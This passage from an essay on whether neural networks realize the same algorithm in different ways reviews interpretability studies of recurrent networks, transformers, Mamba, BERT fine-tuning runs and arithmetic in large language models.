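Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No other part of the model reads from this unit, so it cannot affect the output.

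Suppose the gender unit is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. Elsewhere in the layer, the model stores number as −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and uses this to choose the verb. A linear map can describe these two values by their sum and their difference:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Gender minus number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
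| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, number is 1, so the model predicts "are" instead of "is". Only the map connects the subject's gender to the verb's number, but the swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it.

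In the made-up example, deleting the gender unit would expose the false connection, because the model's predictions would stay the same. This test would be harder to apply in a real model, where a direction that distinguishes men from women may have other uses.

### Simplicity and new inputs

We could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this would leave only one, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers never settled a similar, earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activity.

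Comparing how well a map fits different networks is more useful than setting an absolute standard of simplicity. If a map fits an untrained network as well as a trained one, its accuracy is not evidence of what the network learned. The linear maps for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model do better in this comparison than the eight-layer map, because their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

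Another option is to test whether a map still works on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalization and prediction are the best way to approach questions about implementation. But the new inputs have to be different enough. The non-linear maps worked on ordinary test sentences they hadn't been trained on, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences used an entirely separate set of names. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general step in the model's procedure.

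### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether we need a unique explanation depends on what we want it for. Several explanations may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network, but having more than one is a problem for someone who wants to understand how the network works. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

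An explanation of one network is useful for another if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on both, even if other explanations would work equally well. The existence of several such explanations is a bigger problem for the claim that two networks run different algorithms, because the networks might share an explanation that nobody has tried.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

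Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose comparing networks directly. They call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation, and any network that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Since exact equivalence is rare in practice, they also define an approximate version:

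$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\ \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1)$ is the set of implementations of $A_1$ under the permitted maps, and likewise for $A_2$. To find the distance $d_H$ between the two sets, we measure how far each implementation is from the nearest one in the other set and take the largest of these distances.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called Congruity:

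1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether the first network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of the second network. Then do the same for the second network.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, and count how often a network was closer to its own variant. If the count is $m$, the score is $1 - |m/n - 1|$.

If the two networks are interchangeable, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. There are $2n$ comparisons, so $m$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, $m$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. Closeness means how well a linear formula can predict each network's activity from the other's, so reordering or rescaling units makes no difference.

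Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

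They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and the Pythia models share a different one. The scores mostly agreed with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two pairs with one model from each family had unexpectedly high scores, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

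The third test compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or punctuation mark and identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 for next-token prediction overall. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

This method doesn't completely avoid the problem of multiple explanations. To make the variants, researchers have to know which parts of a network don't matter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had 85 working circuits, so choosing a different circuit could produce different variants. The definition also depends on which maps are allowed. Citing Sutter and colleagues' result, Sun and Toneva note that if all maps are allowed, every circuit can implement the same uninformative interpretation.

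The score of 0.43 also doesn't settle how finely we should distinguish algorithms. The four sorting algorithms count as one kind if we only ask whether a network sorts, and as several if we ask how it sorts.

Congruity could also be low between networks that run the same algorithm. No linear formula can turn a wave of one frequency into a wave of another, so two Clocks with no frequency in common would probably score low. Researchers would still have to work out what each network does to tell whether a low score reflects different frequencies or different procedures.

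## Recurrent networks, transformers and Mamba

Networks with different architectures have different equations, so they are the closest thing in machine learning to different species. Putnam expected humans and octopuses to realize hunger in different ways, and we might expect two architectures to realize the same algorithm in different ways. Researchers have compared architectures in detail on two kinds of task: remembering a few numbers and continuing a repeated pattern in text.

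### Fixed points in a three-bit memory

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained four recurrent architectures on several simple tasks. In one task, the network has three inputs that are usually 0 but occasionally jump to 1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to show whether the last jump on the matching input was to 1 or −1, so the network must remember which of eight combinations is current.

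A single unit can remember one input. If $x$ is the input and $h$ is the state, let the next state be

$$h_{\text{new}} = \tanh(2h + 4x),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. While the input is 0, a state of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.64, and finally settles at 0.96. A state of −0.1 settles at −0.96. These are stable fixed points, because the state stays there and returns after a small push. The state 0 is also a fixed point, but an unstable one, since any small push grows. If the state is 0.96 and an input of −1 arrives, the next state is −0.97, which then settles at −0.96. The unit has replaced its old memory with the new one.

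Three such units remember all three inputs. Each has three fixed points, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, arranged as a cube:

| Position on the cube | Fixed points | Unstable directions |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 0 |
| Middles of edges | 12 | 1 |
| Middles of faces | 6 | 2 |
| Centre | 1 | 3 |

The corners hold the eight memories. The other points lie on the boundaries between them, so a small push from the middle of an edge sends the state to one of two corners. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this kind of structure in trained networks with 64 to 256 units. A typical network had eight stable fixed points and others with one, two or three unstable directions.

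### Geometry or fixed points?

One of the four architectures was a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network, and the other three had gates that control how much of the old state is kept. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also varied the activation function (ReLU or tanh), the width and the penalty on large weights, and trained every combination from 30 seeds. They compared the resulting 2,880 networks for each task in two ways.

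To compare geometry, they measured how closely linear transformations could match one network's activity to another's. This measure ignores differences in rotation and stretching, but not bending. By this measure, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. To compare fixed points, they started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points, recorded where the state went, and drew the results as a graph. On the three-bit task, these graphs were very similar across all four architectures.

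The graph describes the algorithm better than the geometry does, because it shows which states the network can hold and how it moves between them. The geometry shows where those states lie. If we bent the cube and adjusted the network's calculations to match, the network would keep the same memories and make the same transitions. A difference in geometry alone therefore does not meet condition (iii).

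A result from a different task supports this. Networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. Trained ReLU networks were more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks on the geometric measure. Untrained networks don't perform the task, so the measure must depend heavily on something other than the algorithm.

However, the graph captures only part of the algorithm. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed it with the inputs held at 0, so it doesn't show how the state responds to a jump. They also had to discard the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10 per cent of the total, and these may have worked differently from the rest. In the adding task, the graphs clustered by activation function, though not strongly by architecture. Vanilla networks kept the running total in one direction of their activity, while gated networks spread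 it over many. If those directions all have the same function, this is like splitting a unit of the |x| network in two.

The agreement between architectures would also mean less if the task made it inevitable. A network that has to hold any of eight outputs for as long as necessary seems to need eight stable states. The graph would then only restate the function, as an overly coarse description of a brain area does.

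### Memory without stable fixed points

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that a network can solve the three-bit task without stable fixed points. They trained 40 ordinary networks of one architecture on the task, and a linear formula could predict any one network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. They then trained a new network with a penalty that increased the better a linear formula could predict an ordinary network's activity from the new one's. Penalizing how well the new network's activity could be predicted from an ordinary one's wouldn't have worked, because the new network could have kept the ordinary solution and added irrelevant activity to it.

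The new network learned the task without a stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs. Another network, penalized for resembling either of the earlier two, had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but none was stable. The activity of both networks oscillated. Two clock hands turning at the same speed show how a system that never settles can store a memory. The angle between them stays the same, so it can store one bit, depending on whether they start out pointing the same way or opposite ways. Qian and Pehlevan compare their networks to an earlier theory of memory that works this way.

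If S1 groups networks that perform the three-bit task and S2 sorts them by how they hold a memory, the ordinary and penalized networks meet conditions (ii) and (iii). Condition (i) is less certain because the penalized networks' outputs had small but visible errors, and Polger and Shapiro cited poorer performance as a reason not to count the rewired ferrets as multiple realization. But one of the penalized networks did moderately better than the ordinary ones when the inputs were very noisy, so its method isn't just a worse version of theirs. The evidence for condition (iv) comes from the adding task, where the penalized networks differed from the ordinary ones far more than the ordinary ones differed among themselves.

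These networks are therefore a good candidate for two realizations of one function, even though they share an architecture. The vanilla and gated networks seem to use the same memory mechanism despite their different architectures.

Without the penalty, Qian and Pehlevan's networks all learned the ordinary solution, but other researchers have found varied solutions without such a penalty. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) groups the solutions to each of several tasks into a few types, based partly on how the networks behave outside their training conditions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several distinct solutions to one task. Given these later results, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) makes too strong a claim when it cites the 2019 study as showing that networks trained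 on the same task converge to dynamically equivalent solutions.

### Induction in a transformer and in Mamba

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a text mentions "Marta Lopez" and later "Marta" again, "Lopez" is a good guess for the next token. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern in this way, so that after A B … A the model predicts B.

A transformer can do this with two attention heads, which are separate attention calculations with their own weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses the mechanism in a small two-layer model:

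1. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "Lopez" now also contains the information that "Marta" came before it.
2. At the second "Marta", an induction head in the next layer looks for a position that came after "Marta". It finds "Lopez" and raises that token's logit.

The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

Mamba is a language-model architecture that carries a running state instead of using attention. At each token it lets the old state decay, writes new information into it and reads from it, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains. In simplified form,

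$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the information that arrives with token $t$ and $y_t$ is the output. The numbers $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ depend on the token, so the model can preserve its state at one token and largely replace it at another. Before each update, a short convolution mixes the token with the three before it, using the same weights everywhere in the text.

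Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same collection of text. They looked for Mamba's induction mechanism by replacing single internal values with their values from a text that had a different A or B. For gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, they measured how far the logit of B fell:

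| Value replaced in layer 17 | Average fall in B's logit |
|---|---|
| State just before the second A | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Input to the state at A or at B | 0.01 or less |
| Input to the state one token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |

Replacing the state in any other layer had much less effect. Further replacements showed that the convolution combines A with B, but that the combination enters the state one token late. In "Marta Lopez sang", Mamba stores the pair at "sang", while a transformer stores it at "Lopez". Wang and colleagues saw the same offset in a task like the one about Juana and Kristi, and they don't know what it is for. They still conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm, because both combine neighbouring tokens, store the result and retrieve it later.

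### Does the offset matter?

Wang and colleagues don't discuss multiple realization, but we can apply the four conditions to their result. Let S1 group models that run this induction algorithm, and let S2 sort them by how their parts carry out its steps.

Condition (iii) requires that the offset contribute to induction. When the gap is long, it makes no difference whether the pair enters the state at "Lopez" or at "sang", since both come well before the second "Marta". Moving the storage position alone might ruin the prediction, but a fair test would also adjust the parts that depend on it, as with the rescaled unit. The offset by itself therefore seems to fail condition (iii).

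The offset could matter if the name repeats immediately, as in "Marta Lopez Marta". The token after "Lopez" is the second "Marta", so Mamba would store the pair only at the step where it has to use it. It might still succeed, because it updates its state before reading from it. Wang and colleagues tested no gap shorter than eight tokens. Even if Mamba failed on immediate repeats, the offset would correspond only to a difference in how well the models continue patterns. Condition (iv) would then exclude the offset, as it excludes the difference between a slow watch and a fast one.

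The offset also varies among Mamba models. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall pairs. Given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model should answer 3. Of the ten Mamba models that learned this at least partly, nine moved information about the letter to the token after its number, which is the same offset, and one moved it to the number itself. Mamba can therefore do the task without the offset, which is another reason not to treat the offset as a sign of a different kind of mechanism.

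### One layer or two

At first, Arora and colleagues seemed to have found a much larger difference. They changed the relevant letter in the text, so that the model could no longer answer. Then they restored the original internal values at one position, just before the second layer. For models of width 256, the average probability of the correct answer was as follows:

| Model | Original text | Letter changed | Values restored at the number | Values restored at the final letter |
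|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The attention model stored the link between letter and number at the number's position and retrieved it in the second layer. Mamba moved the answer to the final letter's position in its first layer. Arora and colleagues called Mamba's method "direct retrieval" and contrasted it with induction.

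They then looked inside Mamba's first layer. The convolution links the letter to its number, and the running state only retrieves the link. They concluded that Mamba performs induction after all, since they define induction as making an association and then retrieving it. Whether the two models shared an algorithm had depended on how detailed the description was, because recording only what passes between layers made a two-step process look like a single step.

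The convolution mattered more than the offset. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the recall task. It did learn a harder task without it, in which related symbols may not be adjacent. In that case, Mamba made the association in one layer and retrieved it in the next, as the attention models do.

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied how models with seven or eight billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, a "gather" head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an "aggregate" head combines these summaries to pick the letter of the correct option. Disabling either head in a shortened version of the model reduced its score from 66 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Bick and colleagues found the same two roles in two Mamba models, but these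 shifted less sharply between tokens and needed more heads.

Kim's objection about inherited traits applies to Llamba, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. The other model, Falcon-Mamba, is better evidence of convergence.

### Similar features

Wang and colleagues also compared what the models represent. They found almost no similarity between individual units, so they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. One feature might respond only to opening brackets, and another to any mention of a dog. For each feature in Pythia, they found the feature in the other model whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

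| Pythia compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, and so twice as many candidates for the best match. But RWKV, another recurrent language model, gave nearly the same result.

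The comparison with another seed gives the kind of baseline that condition (iv) needs, but it compares representations, which is not enough to show that the models use the same algorithm. Two models can represent the same information and compute with it differently, as the Clock and the Pizza do with numbers placed on a circle. Most of the closest matches were also simple features that respond to a single token, which we would expect to find in almost any language model.

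### What an architectural label leaves open

The difference between attention and a running state is a better candidate for multiple realization than the offset. Attention can access every earlier token separately, while Mamba has to store any information used later in a fixed-size state.

One objection is that Mamba and transformers can imitate each other. In the simplified Mamba equations with $a = \tfrac12$ and $b = c = 1$, the inputs 4, 2 and 6 produce a state of 4, then 2 + 2 = 4, and then 2 + 6 = 8. Looking back at all three inputs and adding them with weights of ¼, ½ and 1 gives the same result, since 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) calls such weights attention scores, and *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) lists an "equivalent attention matrix" for Mamba. In the other direction, a transformer can read text one token at a time if it keeps a record of all the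 earlier tokens. This record is also a running state, but it grows with the text, so a state of fixed size can match it only to a limited extent.

As with the formulas for |x|, equal results don't show that the methods are the same. If we set the running state to 0 after the second input, the final result is 6, because the first two inputs are lost. The calculation that looks back has no single value that contains both, so removing the second input leaves the first in place and gives 7. Mamba's state is a bottleneck that attention doesn't have, which may be why the Mamba model in the recall task reached only 90 per cent with 32 pairs to remember.

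A transformer and a Mamba model that perform induction could meet all four conditions on texts short enough for both to succeed. They share the algorithm, they retrieve the stored pair by different operations, those operations produce the answer, and the difference in mechanism doesn't correspond to any difference in success. This conclusion is tentative, partly because Wang and colleagues compared the circuits only qualitatively. Someone who insists on matched grain could reply that "store and retrieve" is a coarse description and "reads a fixed-size state" is a finer one. The finer description is justified if we want to predict how recall declines as the number of pairs grows, but not if we only want to know why changing the first "Marta" removes the prediction of "Lopez".

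This argument depends on what the trained models do, not only on their architecture labels. If S2 sorted networks by architecture, any transformer and any Mamba model would automatically meet condition (ii), as any two networks do if S2 sorts them by their exact weights. Condition (iii) would still require the architectural difference to affect how they perform the task, which it may not. For example, vanilla and gated networks differ in architecture but share a cube of fixed points, and a network with full attention can learn the Pizza algorithm, as one with constant attention does.

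The architecture label doesn't settle the question of grain either, because architecture is neither a finer nor a coarser description than algorithm. Qian and Pehlevan's networks use different memory mechanisms despite having the same architecture. Networks with different architectures can also use the same algorithm.

Architecture affects which algorithm a network is likely to learn, because it makes some operations easier than others. Attention makes it easy to pick out one earlier token, but the computation required rises steeply with the length of the text. A running state carries a summary forward with little computation, but makes it hard to recover every detail. Bick and colleagues found that hybrid models, which have both kinds of layer, learn to use attention for the aggregate step. In their experiments, replacing a single gather or aggregate head in a trained Mamba model with attention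 raised its score on the multiple-choice questions far more than putting attention anywhere else.

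## Language models trained with different seeds and sizes

Many of the language models that researchers compare have the same architecture and differ only in seed or size. It is harder to tell whether two of them realize the same algorithm than it is for networks trained on modular addition, because nobody has a complete account of the algorithms behind most of what language models do. Researchers may know only that two models get similar scores, or that both contain a component that resembles a known one.

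### Heads that look one token back

Previous-token heads, which supply one step of induction in transformers, are a familiar part of this sort. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for them in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. There were nine seeds of each size, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Trott gave the models ten English stories at 16 points in their training and measured how much of each head's attention went to the token just before the current one:

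$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to the previous token when it processes token $i$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a head processes "Marta Lopez sang". If 0.9 of its attention at "Lopez" goes to "Marta", and 0.7 of its attention at "sang" goes to "Lopez", its score is 0.8.

At all four model sizes, the highest score in a model began to climb after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95 per cent of the variance in these scores. Larger models started slightly earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low and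 rise to a plateau will be strongly correlated.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and positions varied even more between sizes. Trott concludes that the heads are systematic in "*when* but not *where*" they appear.

### Does a head's position matter?

A head's position within a layer doesn't matter, as Trott points out, because heads can be reordered just as units can. Moving a head to another layer is a bigger change. An induction head can use what a previous-token head has copied only if that head is in an earlier layer. If we moved the previous-token head from layer 3 to layer 4 and left the induction head in layer 4, induction would fail.

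But a fair test would move the induction head too. Induction depends on the order of the two heads, so a difference in layer number that preserves the order fails condition (iii). Finding a function in a different place doesn't show that its mechanism is different. Aizawa made a similar point about brains when he argued that finding a function in the same place doesn't show that it has the same mechanism.

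When a head appears is also irrelevant to condition (iii), since this is part of the model's history and doesn't affect how the finished head works. Trott suggests that similar development can still make us more confident that two circuits are the same. That seems reasonable as long as we treat it as evidence and not as part of what makes them the same. The higher peak in larger models is a difference of degree, which condition (iv) would probably exclude.

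All these verdicts assume that the heads perform the same function, which Trott didn't test. Two heads could both attend to the previous token but pass on different information, because separate weights determine what a head copies from the tokens it attends to. Trott acknowledges this limitation and considers a shared function the only strictly necessary requirement for calling two circuits the same. Until someone checks what the heads contribute to the models' predictions, we can't say that the heads meet condition (i).

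Other studies have found similar regularities in development. Trott reports that Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that their development was fairly well aligned across model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared Pythia models with 14 and 410 million parameters and found that attention heads that may help resolve ambiguous words developed similarly in both.

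### One hundred versions of BERT

Researchers found similar previous-token heads but didn't test what the heads do. An older experiment, reported by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started from behaviour. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, further on one task. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier, which turns BERT's output into an answer.

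The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 models did almost equally well on new MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other sentence. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

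| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| New MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, all words shared, shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 98% |
| HANS, all words shared, shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |
| – sentence with an added phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| – passive sentence | 0% | 4% |

A score of 55 per cent on HANS does not indicate random guessing, which would score 50 per cent, because every model scored at least 93 per cent when the shortcut worked. The best model must therefore have been sensitive to something besides shared words, while the worst almost always gave the answer that the shortcut predicts.

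The range of scores depends on how finely we describe behaviour. If we record only accuracy on ordinary examples, the 100 models all realize one ability. If we include unusual sentences, the models no longer share an ability, and we can split "judging whether a sentence follows" into one kind that relies mostly on words the two sentences share and another that also uses sentence structure.

Splitting a kind requires independent evidence, and HANS provides some. It tests behaviour without reference to the models' weights, and it tests something that anyone using the models would care about. This makes the split easier to defend than splitting modular addition on the grounds that the Clock and the Pizza have different logits.

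Even on ordinary examples, models with similar accuracy sometimes gave different answers. On average, two models gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time. Of the 9,815 MNLI examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. Some models got the other 2,763 right while others got them wrong. If S1 requires exactly the same input-output function, the models fail condition (i) even without the HANS results.

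### Two clusters of strategies

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of the same 100 models. The loss on MNLI stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two models that did well on the difficult word-overlap cases, or of two that did badly. The line between a good model and a bad one crossed a barrier of higher loss.

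Juneja and colleagues then grouped the models by the size of these barriers and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster seemed to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. They also found clusters among models trained to recognize paraphrases, which also differed in how well they handled rearranged words.

The two clusters can't consist of rearranged copies of one network, because the models gave different answers on HANS.

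Each cluster does better on one kind of difficult case, so the comparison with a slow watch and a fast one doesn't fit. HANS also tests for a second shortcut, which is to accept any complete clause in the first sentence as following from it. A model using this shortcut would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Models that avoided this mistake tended to belong to the cluster that ignores structure, perhaps because a model has to recognize a clause before it can use the shortcut.

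The clusters may not divide sharply. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the models by their HANS scores as essentially equivalent to sorting them by their barriers. Juneja and colleagues are more cautious, noting that models in the better cluster behave slightly more like those in the other cluster the closer they are to the boundary. A gradual transition makes condition (ii) harder to establish, although there could still be two kinds of mechanism, since a model could combine them. Condition (ii) is also harder to establish because Juneja and colleagues inferred the strategies from errors and barriers, without tracing the steps inside a model.

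Condition (iii) is also uncertain. The two clusters count as two ways of scoring 84 per cent on MNLI only if the difference between them helps produce that score. Both clusters might handle ordinary sentences the same way and differ only on sentences like those in HANS. But Juneja and colleagues found that the distribution of MNLI scores differed between the clusters, which suggests that the difference isn't confined to unusual sentences.

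All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT weights, so their similarities are weak evidence of convergence. The shared starting point also makes their differences more surprising. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if researchers also repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds.

### Circles and lines for ordinary addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked inside three large language models, each with about six to eight billion parameters, to see how they add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

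In all three models, they found that a number's representation combines positions on several circles with a position along a line, a shape they call a generalized helix. The period of a circle is how far we have to count before we return to the starting point. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. For 36 + 59, the circles give:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Possible answers up to 198 |
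|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | All odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Numbers that end in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Numbers that end in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The shorter periods determine the last digit, and the line can separate 95 from 195.

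Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J in most detail and describe its procedure as follows:

1. The model represents each input as a helix at that input's own position in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The feed-forward layers from 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum. (A feed-forward layer is the part of a transformer layer that contains units like those in Model A's ReLU layer.)
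4. Later feed-forward layers use this helix to raise the logit of the answer.

To test the account, they replaced the model's internal values with values calculated from the fitted helix. At some layers, a helix for the sum with nine adjustable components was better at restoring the correct answer than a standard statistical summary with 27. They also fitted wave formulas to the inputs of the most important one per cent of GPT-J's units. When these formulas replaced the real inputs, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real ones.

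They call this the Clock algorithm, but acknowledge that they couldn't isolate how the model gets from the two input helices to the helix for the sum. Clock and Pizza differ at exactly this step, and both produce the same circle for the answer. The evidence therefore shows that GPT-J adds with circles, but not which of the two procedures it uses.

Llama and GPT-J may differ at this step because their feed-forward layers are designed differently. Each unit in Llama's layers calculates two numbers from its input, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, and multiplies the two. GPT-J's units have no such multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum accounted for less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models', and they suspect that Llama's design is the reason. The two models could be a genuine case of multiple realization if Llama multiplies coordinates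 directly and GPT-J combines them in some other way, but the difference in design isn't enough to show this.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They hold that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each raise the logits of some possible answers.

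Most of their analysis concerns Llama-3-8B. They replaced the activity of individual units with its value on another problem and found that about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these units respond to a recognizable pattern. One responds strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty other numbers. Other units raise the logits of other sets of numbers, and their combined effect is largest for the correct answer.

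Nikankin and colleagues sorted units automatically by comparing the problems that activated each one with the problems that fit a given rule. If the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, they counted the unit as following the rule. This method classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each of the four arithmetic operations.

The "clock" and "bag of heuristics" accounts of addition both describe GPT-J, so they don't give us two realizers. As with the permutation networks, the two accounts may be compatible. Suppose a unit receives a wave with period 10 that peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5 and falls to 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. If the unit becomes active only above 0.9, it follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". Kantamneni and Tegmark described what units receive, which can be a smooth wave, while Nikankin and colleagues described when units respond, which can look like a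 rule.

Some rules are harder to translate. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65, so it can't by itself explain a unit that responds only to results between 150 and 180. The wave and the position along the line might explain it together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. This fits the GPT-J results, where the wave formulas left about a quarter of the performance unexplained.

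The remaining disagreement is partly about how detailed the description should be. We find many rules if we describe each unit separately, but we may find a procedure if we describe what the units achieve together. The less detailed description is useful only if it lets us predict something that a list of rules doesn't, such as what happens when we move a sum from one task to another.

### Adding months with decimal numbers

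*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of prediction for Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that language models represent months on a circle with 12 places, so we might have expected it to start at August and move six places round.

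They first used distributed alignment search, with linear maps, to find where the model stores the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. They repeated this separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. In every case, the inputs were available just before the feed-forward layer of layer 18, and the answer appeared just after it. Then they swapped values between tasks:

- When they moved the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Swaps from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours all had the predicted result at least 40 per cent of the time.
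- When they moved the answer from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60 per cent of swaps from months into sums had the predicted result, if we include cases where the model's answer was exactly 100 too high.

The circles explain the extra 100. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it reasons about months.

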